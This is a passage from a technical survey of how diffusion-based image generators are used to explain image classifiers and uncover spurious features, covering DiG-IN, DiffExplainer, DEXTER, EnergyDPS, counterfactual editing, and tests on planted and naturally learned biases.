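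They then compared CLIP with ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP here is a *zero-shot* classifier, meaning that it had no training on those labels. The search found pictures that CLIP confidently put in the wrong class:

- a waffle, labelled "waffle iron";
- a stone arch bridge, labelled "steel arch bridge";
- a spoon on a wooden table, labelled "wooden spoon";
- the words "space bar" in front of a picture of outer space, labelled "space bar".

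In each case CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name without requiring the object that the whole name describes.

The starting pictures help explain the search results. Stable Diffusion's first picture for "waffle iron" had a CLIP confidence of 1.00 and a ConvNeXt confidence of 0.51. CLIP's confidence couldn't rise any further, so the search could only increase the difference by removing whatever ConvNeXt's confidence depended on, which was apparently the iron. For "steel arch bridge", the confidences already differed widely on the first picture (0.71 and 0.01), so anyone who had compared the models on a few generated bridges could have noticed this without a search. For "space bar", both confidences were low on the first picture (0.09 and 0.01), and the search raised CLIP's to 1.00. This is a better example of an error that a prepared prompt would not have revealed.

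Since all these pictures are synthetic, Augustin and colleagues looked for real ones in LAION-5B, which contains several billion captioned images from the web. Searches for arch bridges and for spoons on wooden tables returned many photographs that CLIP misclassified in the expected way. The other two errors were less clear. ConvNeXt was also confident that some real waffles were waffle irons, probably because the two often appear together in ImageNet. Very few real images combined a bar with outer space.

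The bridge error also turned up in ImageNet, in the viaduct photographs that CLIP mislabelled. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so 14 per cent is seven pictures, too few to notice in an overall accuracy figure for 1,000 classes.

The CLIP errors stayed much the same when a vision transformer replaced ConvNeXt as the second model, which suggests that they belong to CLIP. A comparison between two ImageNet classifiers is harder to interpret. ConvNeXt labelled an empty wine glass "goblet" and the vision transformer labelled it "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both as wrong, since ImageNet has no class for the object. Other differences were not errors, such as ConvNeXt's higher confidence for colourful shower curtains and the transformer's for grey ones. The search can also miss errors that both models share. If both had learned from ImageNet that graffiti means "freight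 car", their confidences would be similar on a graffitied wall, and the search would not be steered towards such an image.

### Searching for a prompt

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) adjusts only the text prompt. It replaces some of the prompt's words with trainable vectors and improves them by following the classifier's gradient. It draws new starting noise in every round, because a prompt trained on one noise pattern can no longer produce varied pictures. The result is a prompt that can generate many pictures, where DiG-IN returns only one, and a viewer can look for what those pictures have in common.

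The fixed words in the prompt give the user some control over the search. For example, starting the prompt with "a texture of" or "a shape of" shows which textures or shapes raise the score for a class.

Pennisi and colleagues compared DiffExplainer with older forms of activation maximisation, including a 2016 method that searches through a GAN, on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network from the early 2010s. For "bee", the GAN produced bees and DiffExplainer produced flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer showed dogs, snow and trees without a sled, and for "flagpole" it showed the American flag. Pennisi and colleagues regard the missing objects as the main advantage of their method. They argue that the GAN can only produce the sort of picture it was trained on, so it adds a bee whether or not the classification depends on one.

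If CaffeNet labels a picture of flowers "bee", flowers can be enough for the label, but this doesn't show that they affect it more than bees do. The search may also have stopped at the first image that worked, since Pennisi and colleagues report that the search depends on its random starting point and sometimes gets stuck on unclear images.

They also used missing objects to detect spurious features automatically. For each of a class's five most important neurons, DiffExplainer makes ten pictures that excite both the neuron and the class. A segmentation model then looks for the class object, and the program labels the neuron spurious if the object covers too little of the pictures. They tested this on 90 classes from Salient ImageNet. For animals and other living things, the program's labels matched the human labels more than 80 per cent of the time in classes where people had labelled all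 five neurons spurious, or none of them. In mixed classes agreement was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, which came from heat maps and feature attacks. They may be right, but this comparison can't show whether the human labels or the program's labels are wrong.

In a user study comparing DiffExplainer with the feature attack, 100 computer science students saw photographs with a highlighted region and rated how closely a generated image resembled that region, from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 and the feature attack's averaged 2.40. The difference is statistically clear, but 3.08 is close to the middle of the scale.

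### DEXTER: from a prompt to a written report

DiffExplainer's trained vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody can read the prompt it finds. Pennisi and colleagues also tried a version that had to choose one real word. For "bee" on another network, it returned "a picture of flower cluster". *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) developed this version into a full method that ends with a written report.

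1. **Template.** The prompt has blanks, as in "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", with up to six of them.
2. **Filling the blanks.** BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank. A trainable vector in front of the sentence shifts these scores. It is the only thing that the program trains.
3. **Choosing a word.** The program picks a word at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If "flower", "bee" and "sea" score 2, 1.5 and 0 and there are no other words, it picks them 57, 35 and 8 per cent of the time. A choice between words has no gradient, so the program uses that of a smooth approximation, a technique called Gumbel-softmax.
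4. **Translation.** Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a different vocabulary from BERT's, so a table matches the words that both contain. Words without a match become zeros, and the search learns to avoid them.
5. **Picture and score.** Stable Diffusion generates a picture in four steps, the classifier scores it, and the gradient goes back through the whole chain to the vector.

The gradient is too weak to train the vector reliably after passing through all these models. DEXTER therefore stores the best word so far for each blank and also trains the vector to make BERT predict that word. The best word is the one with the lowest average loss over all the rounds in which it appeared, so a single lucky round is not enough. For example, suppose "flower" is the current best word, with an average loss of 0.4, and "sea" has losses of 2.0 and then 0.1. The average for "sea" is 1.05, so "flower"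 stays.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this addition on 30 classes. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from the final prompt and counted how many the classifier put in the intended class. With several blanks, the average was 12 without the memory and 75 with it.

The prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name scored 65, so the search gained only ten points overall. DEXTER raised the score from 43 to 63 for the 15 classes whose important neurons were all spurious, but only from 86 to 88 for the 15 whose important neurons were all core. So DEXTER is most useful where the classifier relies on something that the class name doesn't mention, although results varied greatly between classes.

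#### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is an artificial test in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. When applied to a classifier trained on it, DEXTER chose words that don't describe birds: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. For blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with few blond men, it chose "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

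Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to repair the classifiers. With CLIP, they compared every training photograph with the words for each class. A landbird photograph that matched "sea" and "lake" better than "woods" and "fence" went into a group of landbirds on water. They then retrained the classifiers with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the worst results.

| Training method | CelebA, accuracy on the worst group | Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group |
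|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Groups from correct labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Groups from captions of misclassified photographs | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER, which also uses a language model to guess the biases | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER does about as well as methods that find the bias by studying the training photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues' description of it as data-free applies only to how it finds the words, because sorting the photographs and retraining still require the training set. Both datasets also contain a single strong bias that a common word can describe.

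#### Reports on age classifiers

To produce a written report, DEXTER collects 50 pictures that the classifier puts in the chosen class. GPT-4o mini captions each one, and a second copy of GPT-4o mini reads the captions, describes what they have in common and decides whether the class is biased.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the reports on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on a balanced selection from FairFaces, a collection of face photographs, and another on a selection with too many men among the younger people and too many women among the older ones. The report on the biased classifier's younger class mentions the men only as a "slight focus", after two paragraphs on skin tone and idealised faces. The report on its older class mentions a predominance of women, along with youthful features and light skin. For the balanced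 classifier, both reports find no significant bias, though one raises a concern about serious facial expressions. The reports contain the right answer, but a reader who didn't already know it would have trouble telling it apart from the other suspected biases.

The user study could not reveal this problem. The 100 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew which bias each classifier had and rated how accurately the report identified its presence or absence, giving an average of 4.0 out of 5. The reports also had an average similarity of 0.90 to ones that the same models wrote from the real training photographs, on a scale where identical texts score 1. All the reports follow one template, so they would be somewhat similar regardless of their conclusions about bias.

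In the other half of the study, participants compared generated images with the region a heat map had highlighted in a photograph, and said what kind of similarity they saw. They more often chose shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer, and meaning or context for DEXTER. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran a more objective check on whether GPT-4o mini had invented things. They extracted the main visual cues from each of 30 reports, added them to the plain class prompt, and generated new pictures. The share that the classifier recognised rose from 65 to 81 per cent. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The largest fall was 17 points, for "rifle", after they added people in dark clothing to the prompt. Some of the gains are ambiguous. The classifier recognised none of the pictures generated from "A picture of a puck", but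 adding ice hockey to the prompt raised the share to 79 per cent. The classifier may use the hockey scene to recognise a puck, or Stable Diffusion may draw a better puck when the prompt mentions hockey.

DEXTER can also compare networks. It labelled the class "jeep" as biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in a robust one. It labelled "baseball player" as biased in all four networks it examined, which suggests that the bias comes from the training data rather than the design of any one network.

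### Compared with classic feature visualisation

| Method | What the search adjusts | Result | Other models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Phases of the image's waves | One image | None |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and text, separately at each step | One image | Stable Diffusion, plus a vision-language model to start neuron images |
| DiffExplainer | A few vectors in the prompt | A prompt for many images | Stable Diffusion |
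| DEXTER | One vector that influences the choice of words | Words, images and a report | BERT, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o mini |

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared MACO with DiffExplainer on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The features were directions learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They tuned both methods to reach similar activations, and four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept. MACO averaged 1.92 and DiffExplainer 1.95, so the generator made practically no difference. The raters disagreed widely, with averages for MACO between 1.02 and 2.77. Zhou and colleagues' own method, which uses the feature to steer a diffusion model directly, without a prompt, averaged 2.92. DiffExplainer's weakness therefore seems to come from searching through prompts rather than from using a generator.

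Prompts appear to do better when the target is a class score, perhaps because classes have names. Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to estimate whether images looked more like a "good photo" or a "bad photo". DEXTER scored 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89, and three older methods between 0.37 and 0.82. The test measures photographic quality, which diffusion models are designed to produce, and the older methods date from 2015 and 2016.

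Searching over words works least well for inner features. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4 on a feature where the other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature, but a plausible explanation is that the feature seemed to respond to a wing-like pattern, which a few dictionary words may not specify precisely enough.

A search through a generator also takes longer. On the same graphics processor, MACO needed 48 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory per image, while DiffExplainer needed 217 seconds and 28 gigabytes. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class to find its words, then 15 seconds to produce 100 pictures and the report. Zhou and colleagues took 4,252 seconds to search all of ImageNet for the images that most excite a feature, though one pass could record the activations of every feature at once.

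A longer chain of models gives more ways for something other than the classifier to shape the result. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this by giving DEXTER misleading starting words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, with 77 of 100 pictures in the right class, compared with 75 without the misleading words. This shows that DEXTER can recover from a bad start, but a bias that BERT or Stable Diffusion introduces in every round would be much harder for the search to correct.

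## Does the picture show the classifier or the image generator?

A search without a generative prior mostly finds noise. Adding a prior produces pictures, but part of their content comes from the generator, and a viewer can't tell which part. For example, a bright sky above a freight car could come from the classifier or the generator.

Methods without a generator still have some of this problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that the penalties in classic feature visualisation are also assumptions about what pictures look like. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is the unit's response, R is the penalty and λ is its weight, finds the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)) · exp(s(x)). The first factor acts as a crude generator. If R discourages fine detail, a smooth picture may be due to R rather than the unit.

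They defend natural photographs as the better reference because people can interpret them and the networks under study were trained on them. They concede that this reference can hide evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural.

### The tilted distribution

Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among natural images and s(x) the activation it produces. Zhou and colleagues look for the distribution q that reaches a required average activation m and otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over pictures drawn from q. The solution is

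q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β, the strength of the pull, rises with m. To see why, take any other distribution r. Substituting the formula for q gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · E_r[s] − log Z,

where E_r[s] is the average activation under r. If r also reaches m, the last two terms are at least as large as they are for q, and KL(r‖q) is never negative. So no such r is closer to natural images than q.

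Suppose a beach picture has p = 0.2 and s = 3, and an odd texture has p = 0.000001 and s = 10. Without the pull, the beach is 200,000 times as likely as the texture. The pull multiplies the texture's odds relative to the beach by exp(7β). The two are equally likely when exp(7β) = 200,000, which gives β ≈ 1.74.

| β | Weight of the beach | Weight of the texture | Likelier picture |
|---|---|---|---|
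| 0 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | Beach, 200,000 times |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.022 | Beach, about 180 times |
| 1.5 | 18 | 3.3 | Beach, 5.5 times |
| 2 | 81 | 485 | Texture, 6 times |

The classifier and the generator are the same in every row, but a researcher who chose β = 1.5 would probably report that the unit responds to beaches, and one who chose β = 2 would report a texture. The result also depends on the generator. If another generator gave the texture a probability of 0.0001, the crossover would move down to β ≈ 1.09, and a picture with a probability of zero would not appear at any strength.

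Zhou and colleagues prefer this gradual pull to a fixed threshold, which keeps only pictures above a certain activation. In the example, a threshold of 2.9 returns the beach almost every time, while one of 3.1 returns only the texture.

They also found a real feature that behaved somewhat like the example. At low activations, its pictures showed green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activations, they reliably showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation pictures would call the feature a ball detector and overlook its connection to the court.

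### EnergyDPS and the limits of prompts

EnergyDPS, the sampler Zhou and colleagues built on this formula, uses an ImageNet-trained diffusion model without a text prompt. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean picture x̂, computes s(x̂), and adds a multiple of β∇s(x̂) to the usual update, taking the gradient with respect to the noisy picture. It needs no extra training for a new unit, which matters when a network has thousands of features.

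The sampler follows the formula only approximately. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version would draw exactly from q, but this would require computing the effect of the pull at every noise level, which is generally intractable. EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient at the estimated clean picture. In the DINOv3 experiments, it also switched the pull off whenever the activation passed a preset cap.

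People rated EnergyDPS's pictures of DINOv3 features about a point clearer than those of MACO and DiffExplainer. But the gap varied by rater. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The raters' descriptions of EnergyDPS's pictures also agreed slightly more. Each picture took 96 seconds, twice as long as MACO but less than half as long as DiffExplainer.

The pull changed what the generator produced. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues compared sets of 2,000 pictures by KID, a statistical distance. Two sets made without the pull were 0.3 apart. As the feature's average activation rose to 6, 10 and 16, the distance from the pictures made without the pull rose to 30, 49 and 65. So the generator alone doesn't determine the result, but we can't tell from these distances which details in a picture come from it.

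The equation for r also explains why they think text prompts lose information. If r can only be a distribution that some prompt produces, even the best prompt that reaches the required activation takes the pictures further from natural images than q does, by at least the smallest available KL(r‖q). For example, if a neuron responds to ripples and the only prompt that excites it enough is "stormy sea", the pictures will also contain dark skies. The minimum loss is zero if some prompt produces q, so the theorem doesn't establish how much real prompts lose. The ratings suggest that DiffExplainer loses a lot on inner features. DiG-IN is less restricted because it also adjusts the starting noise.

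In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues also steered the pictures towards a caption describing a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, while the match with the caption rose from 4 to 41 and the pictures changed greatly. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and even when the activation is high, the text may have determined most of what the viewer sees.

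### A helper classifier and a class name

In 2022, Augustin and colleagues tried to keep class information out of DVCE's generator by using a diffusion model trained without class labels. They intended every feature of the target class to come from a classifier. To explain an ordinary classifier, however, DVCE also needed a second, adversarially robust classifier.

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the gradients of the classifier under study and the helper while DVCE altered 100 images. The angle was more than 60 degrees in about 98 per cent of cases. This is unsurprising, since two random directions in a space of nearly 200,000 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but it means that DVCE mixes in the helper's gradient at almost every step. Farid and colleagues then ran DVCE with the helper alone,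 and in their examples, leaving out the classifier under study made little difference. They concluded that nobody can attribute the changes solely to that classifier. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to helper models in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*.

Farid and colleagues' own method, LDCE, replaces the helper with a filter. A diffusion model, which accepts class names or text, predicts the noise once with the target class and once without it. The difference between the predictions indicates what the generator associates with that class. LDCE compares this difference with the classifier's gradient at each position in the compressed picture, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle between them exceeds about 50 degrees. Only the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the new class, which is an improvement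 on DVCE.

But the generator now determines which parts of that gradient are used. If a classifier associates graffiti with "freight car" and the generator doesn't, the filter would tend to remove the graffiti, which is what someone looking for biases most needs to see. On ImageNet, LDCE changed the classifier's decision in 98 per cent of cases without the filter and in 83 or 84 per cent with it, depending on the generator. Some of what the filter removed was therefore helping to change the decision. It may have been adversarial noise or real cues that the generator doesn't associate with the class.

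In DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues gave up the separation between classifier and image generator that they had wanted for DVCE. DiG-IN puts the target class in the prompt before using the classifier, so the first version of the new animal shows what Stable Diffusion associates with the class name. Suppose a classifier recognises a redbone, a breed of hound, only by its coat, while Stable Diffusion also draws redbones with longer ears. The prompt changes both the coat and the ears. The classifier's gradient then adjusts only the coat, and the longer ears stay because changes inside the object's mask are not penalised. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the ears mattered to the classifier, but could discover the mistake by restoring the original ears and running the classifier again.

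### Edits that travel together

A generator also learns which attributes occur together. CelebA has few blond men, so suppose a generator trained on it draws 15 blond women for every blond man. If a classifier's score for "blond" depends only on hair, the pull multiplies the probabilities of blond men and blond women by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 15 to 1 for any β. A second classifier gives women one extra point, which raises the ratio to 15e to 1, or about 41 to 1, at β = 1. Four pictures from either search would probably all show women, and a viewer would suspect both classifiers of using gender.

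Similar problems occur when a method edits real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), ACE's edits from "young" to "old" left dark patches on some women's chins. The paper calls this an artefact of the correlation between beards and age among men. That may be right, but a classifier trained on the same faces could have learned the same correlation, and the edited photographs would look the same. In that case, the patches would be a correct and useful finding about the classifier.

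The same ambiguity affects methods for judging counterfactual images. The usual check for small edits penalises changes to any attribute other than the target, which Jeanneret and colleagues found conflicts with detecting spurious correlations. Farid and colleagues likewise warn that this check can make a fault in the classifier look like a fault in the counterfactual method.

Strengthening the generator's instructions can make the problem worse. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that doing so equally for every attribute can exaggerate some that should have stayed fixed, and proposes separate strengths for different groups. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a graph of which attributes influence which others, so that an edit changes only what should follow from it. Both methods give the user more control, but somebody has to supply the attributes or the graph, and neither will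 include a cue nobody thought of.

The concern is older than diffusion models. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), which introduced the autoencoder method DiVE, acknowledged that a generator trained on biased data would likely produce biased counterfactuals, but reported that DiVE still found informative changes on data unlike its training set.

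A suspicious edit can suggest an experiment. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), one method often added glasses to young faces to make a network estimate a higher age. The study compared the network's estimates for original and edited faces to test for a spurious correlation, and found one in the sample images. This comparison is better evidence than the first pictures alone, provided the edit changes only the glasses.

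### Restricting the edit to a region

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, ICLR 2025) begins with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The new picture was realistic and close to the original, but the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption had changed. Sobieski and colleagues argue that such a picture encourages confirmation bias, because a viewer who expects the classifier to use feathers will notice the feathers. They therefore choose a region in advance and change only the pixels inside it. If only the head changes and the label becomes "bulbul", the change to the head must have caused the new label.

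By default, the program uses integrated gradients to select the region. It divides the photograph into small square cells, adds up the sizes of the credits in each, and selects cells from the highest total down until they cover a set share of the picture, such as 10 per cent. If it selected pixels individually, they would be scattered.

A generator trained to complete partly masked photographs, an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, then fills the region. It starts from the masked photograph instead of pure noise, so the classifier's input is always clean outside the region. The classifier's gradient, computed on an estimate of the finished picture, steers the filling towards the target class. The program smooths the gradient over successive steps and rescales it. It also starts from a partly noised version of the original content, so that some of that content survives.

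The table compares several ways of choosing the region, with DVCE as the unrestricted alternative. FID measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, and lower is better.

| Region that may change | Zebra and brown horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by integrated gradients | 94.7% flipped, FID 8.0 | 100%, 17.2 | 100%, 23.0 |
| Whole animal, outlined by another model | 98.9%, 32.8 | 99.4%, 37.2 | 99.2%, 52.0 |
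| Randomly assigned shapes, 10–20% of the picture | 87.6%, 6.7 | 96.6%, 9.0 | 96.9%, 12.4 |
| No restriction (DVCE) | 57.8%, 33.1 | 99.0%, 46.9 | 98.5%, 46.6 |

The improvement in FID is hard to interpret. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the original pixels can make the score look better than it should, and the random shapes score best. When the whole animal may change, FID is about the same as DVCE's for zebras and worse for cats. They attribute the increase in FID mainly to the difficulty of redrawing whole animals and to that test's use of fewer images.

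Editing a randomly shaped region, chosen without reference to the classifier, changed the decision in at least 87 per cent of cases. So a successful edit shows that new content in the region can produce the new label, but it's weak evidence that the original decision depended on that region. Sobieski and colleagues' examples also suggest this. Giving a cat a tiger's colouring on either its paws or its snout produced the label "tiger", and turning one of two cucumbers into a courgette was enough to produce "zucchini".

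The method combines a saliency map, which locates influential pixels, with a counterfactual image, which shows what kind of evidence there would change the label. The edits also test the map. Editing regions chosen by integrated gradients changed the decision more often than editing random regions that were at least as large. The differences were only 3 to 7 percentage points, but editing random regions changed the decision so often that there was little room for a larger difference.

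The combination also inherits the map's errors. If integrated gradients misses the cue, the program edits the wrong place, although a user can draw another region by hand. Luu and colleagues run the same risk by choosing the region with a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM. *FiRe* notes that a fixed region may not adapt well as the evidence in the picture changes. Masks that follow the classifier's gradients, such as MaskDiME's, can change with the evidence. Sobieski and colleagues point out that restricted edits don't show how interactions between objects affect the decision.

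Inside the region, it is still disputed whether the picture shows the classifier or the generator. The generator fills the gap partly from the surroundings, so if an animal is missing from a savannah scene, it may add stripes whether or not the classifier needs them. The restriction makes the generator's contribution easier to locate, but doesn't separate it from the classifier's.

### Separating the two influences

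Repeating the search with several generators would help separate the classifier's effect from the generator's, and the tilted distribution lets us compare the results. Dividing the odds of one picture against another with the pull by the same odds without it cancels p and leaves exp(β(s₁ − s₂)), which is the same for every generator. The odds of a woman rise from 15 to 41, a factor of 2.7, for the classifier that uses gender, and stay at 15 for the one that uses only hair. With a generator that drew blond men and women equally often, 73 per cent of the first classifier's pictures would be of women, compared with 50 per cent of the second's, a difference people could see. In practice the sampler is approximate, so the factors from different generators would agree only roughly.

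Zhou and colleagues tried a second generator, trained on 70,000 faces instead of ImageNet. One measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and another barely changed. They conclude that an explanation holds only relative to the chosen generator. Testing whether people who saw only one generator's pictures named the same concept as people who saw only the other's would be more informative than measuring image quality. The generators would also need different training data, since two models trained on the same web photographs may learn the same coincidental associations.

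Another useful control replaces the classifier's weights with random ones, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, and keeps the generator, prompt and mask the same. Whatever still appears in the picture can't come from what the classifier learned. Farid and colleagues ran a simpler version of this control when they compared DVCE with and without the classifier under study, and DVCE did badly. For DiG-IN, the picture made after changing the caption but before the optimisation could serve as a similar baseline.

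*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) describes a method that could serve as another baseline, though it was designed for a different purpose. The paper treats dependence on a classifier as a weakness, because the classifier may rely on shortcuts, so its method doesn't use one. Instead, the method learns from two sets of images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, which factors the sets share and which distinguish them. It then swaps only the distinguishing factors. The resulting images can't reveal a classifier's shortcut, but comparing them with ordinary counterfactuals would show which changes appear even without a classifier.

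Tests on real photographs provide the strongest confirmation, since no generator is involved. Farid and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and altered them until the network classified them correctly. The edits suggested three kinds of error. The network seemed to miss young bald eagles because they lack white heads, and to confuse painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The researchers then collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and the network misclassified 88 per cent of the young eagles, 74 per cent of the painted spoons and 48 per cent of the closed-toe sandals. Measuring how much the suspected cues contribute to these errors would also require the network's error rates on similar photographs of adult eagles, plain spoons and open-toe sandals.

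Even this check depends on the cue appearing in the generated pictures. C-VCE rarely generates bearded women, so its pictures would give nobody a reason to collect photographs of them.

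## Which methods find biases nobody has named?

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on graffiti can test it on freight cars with and without graffiti. Discovering a spurious feature that nobody has thought of is harder, and how hard depends on the kind of feature. Some features, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, occupy a specific part of the picture. Others, such as blur, a colour tint or a type of background, cover most of it. Still others are missing from the investigator's pictures, as graffiti would be if they showed only clean freight cars.

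### Features with a place in the picture

To test whether explanations expose an unknown bias, researchers need networks whose biases they know and the users don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each biased network, one class was associated with one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the bias by adding the signal to pictures that lacked it. A network counted as biased if the signal moved more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the associated class, and as normal if no signal moved 10 per cent or more to any class.

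They computed saliency maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of a picture. They then measured how similar pairs of maps looked using SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hospital tag.

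| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network, tag present, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, tag present, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Biased against normal network, no tag in the picture | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

Someone who knows about the tag and looks at pictures that contain it will usually see it highlighted, but the maps also highlight it for normal networks, which ignore it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the biased one (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest score in the first two rows on all three datasets, as one might expect, since it behaves much like an edge detector. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a bias until somebody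 edits the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the copyright notice onto a Ferrari.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who hadn't heard about possible spurious signals, the median answer for biased classifiers was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. For normal classifiers, it was 4 in both groups. The maps made people a little warier of the biased classifiers, but the typical answer was still neutral.

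Telling people about the possible signals didn't change the SmoothGrad result. The only group whose median fell below the middle of the scale, to 2, had been told about them and used TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines in advance, so it can only confirm biases the user already suspects.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested more methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They used an ImageNet network with 12 planted associations, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face, inserted somewhere in the photograph. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole photograph. The last four were everyday objects. For example, the network might label a photograph containing a fork as "cicada".

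The saliency-map test used only the inserted pictures, which have an exact location. It compared 16 attribution tools with a simple edge detector on 100 photographs containing a trigger, scoring each map by its correlation with the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other tools, including the plain gradient, beat it modestly on average.

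This measure underrates some maps, though. Suppose a map gives four pixels inside the trigger the credits 1, −1, 1 and −1, and every other pixel zero. A viewer would notice that it marks the right place, but its correlation with the trigger's location is zero. The result is still poor, given that each photograph contained the feature the tools had to find.

#### A search through all of ImageNet

Planted features make scoring easy, but they may not resemble the features networks learn on their own. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for naturally learned spurious features that are *harmful*, meaning that they are enough to produce a label when the class object is absent. Snow is harmful in this sense if a network labels an empty snowfield "wolf", but not if the network only uses it as a hint that an animal may be a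 wolf.

Their procedure combines classic feature visualisation with heat maps and photographs.

1. **Split the class score.** The score is a sum of contributions from the neurons in the last layer before it. For each class, the program records these contributions for all the training pictures and uses principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most.
2. **Draw each component.** Starting from a grey image, the program searches for the change, up to a fixed size, that raises the component most. The network is one trained on adversarial examples, because an ordinary network would return noise.
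3. **Select ten.** From the 128 components that vary most, the program keeps the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class.
4. **Inspect them.** A person looks at each picture, the five training photographs with the most of that component, and a Grad-CAM map of each. The component counts as spurious if the picture and the photographs consistently show something other than the class object, and the heat lies mostly away from the object.

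The first step works because a spurious feature usually appears in only some of a class's pictures. Suppose the car body adds 3 to the "freight car" score in every training picture, and graffiti adds 4 in half of them. The body's contribution never varies, so the analysis leaves it out and returns graffiti as the first component. The same principle applies to real contributions, though they are messier. For hummingbirds, the second component was a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15 per cent of the training pictures.

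Inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes. These included graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala", the American flag for "flagpole" and a jet of water for "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. For "freight car", they sorted the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by the graffiti component and went through the top 625. The adversarially trained network and three ordinary ones all gave the label "freight car" to 179 pictures that didn't contain one. Some photographs of bees on a feeder got the label "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. These tests used no image generator or planted signal, so they are some of the best evidence that a search of this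 kind has found a real bias.

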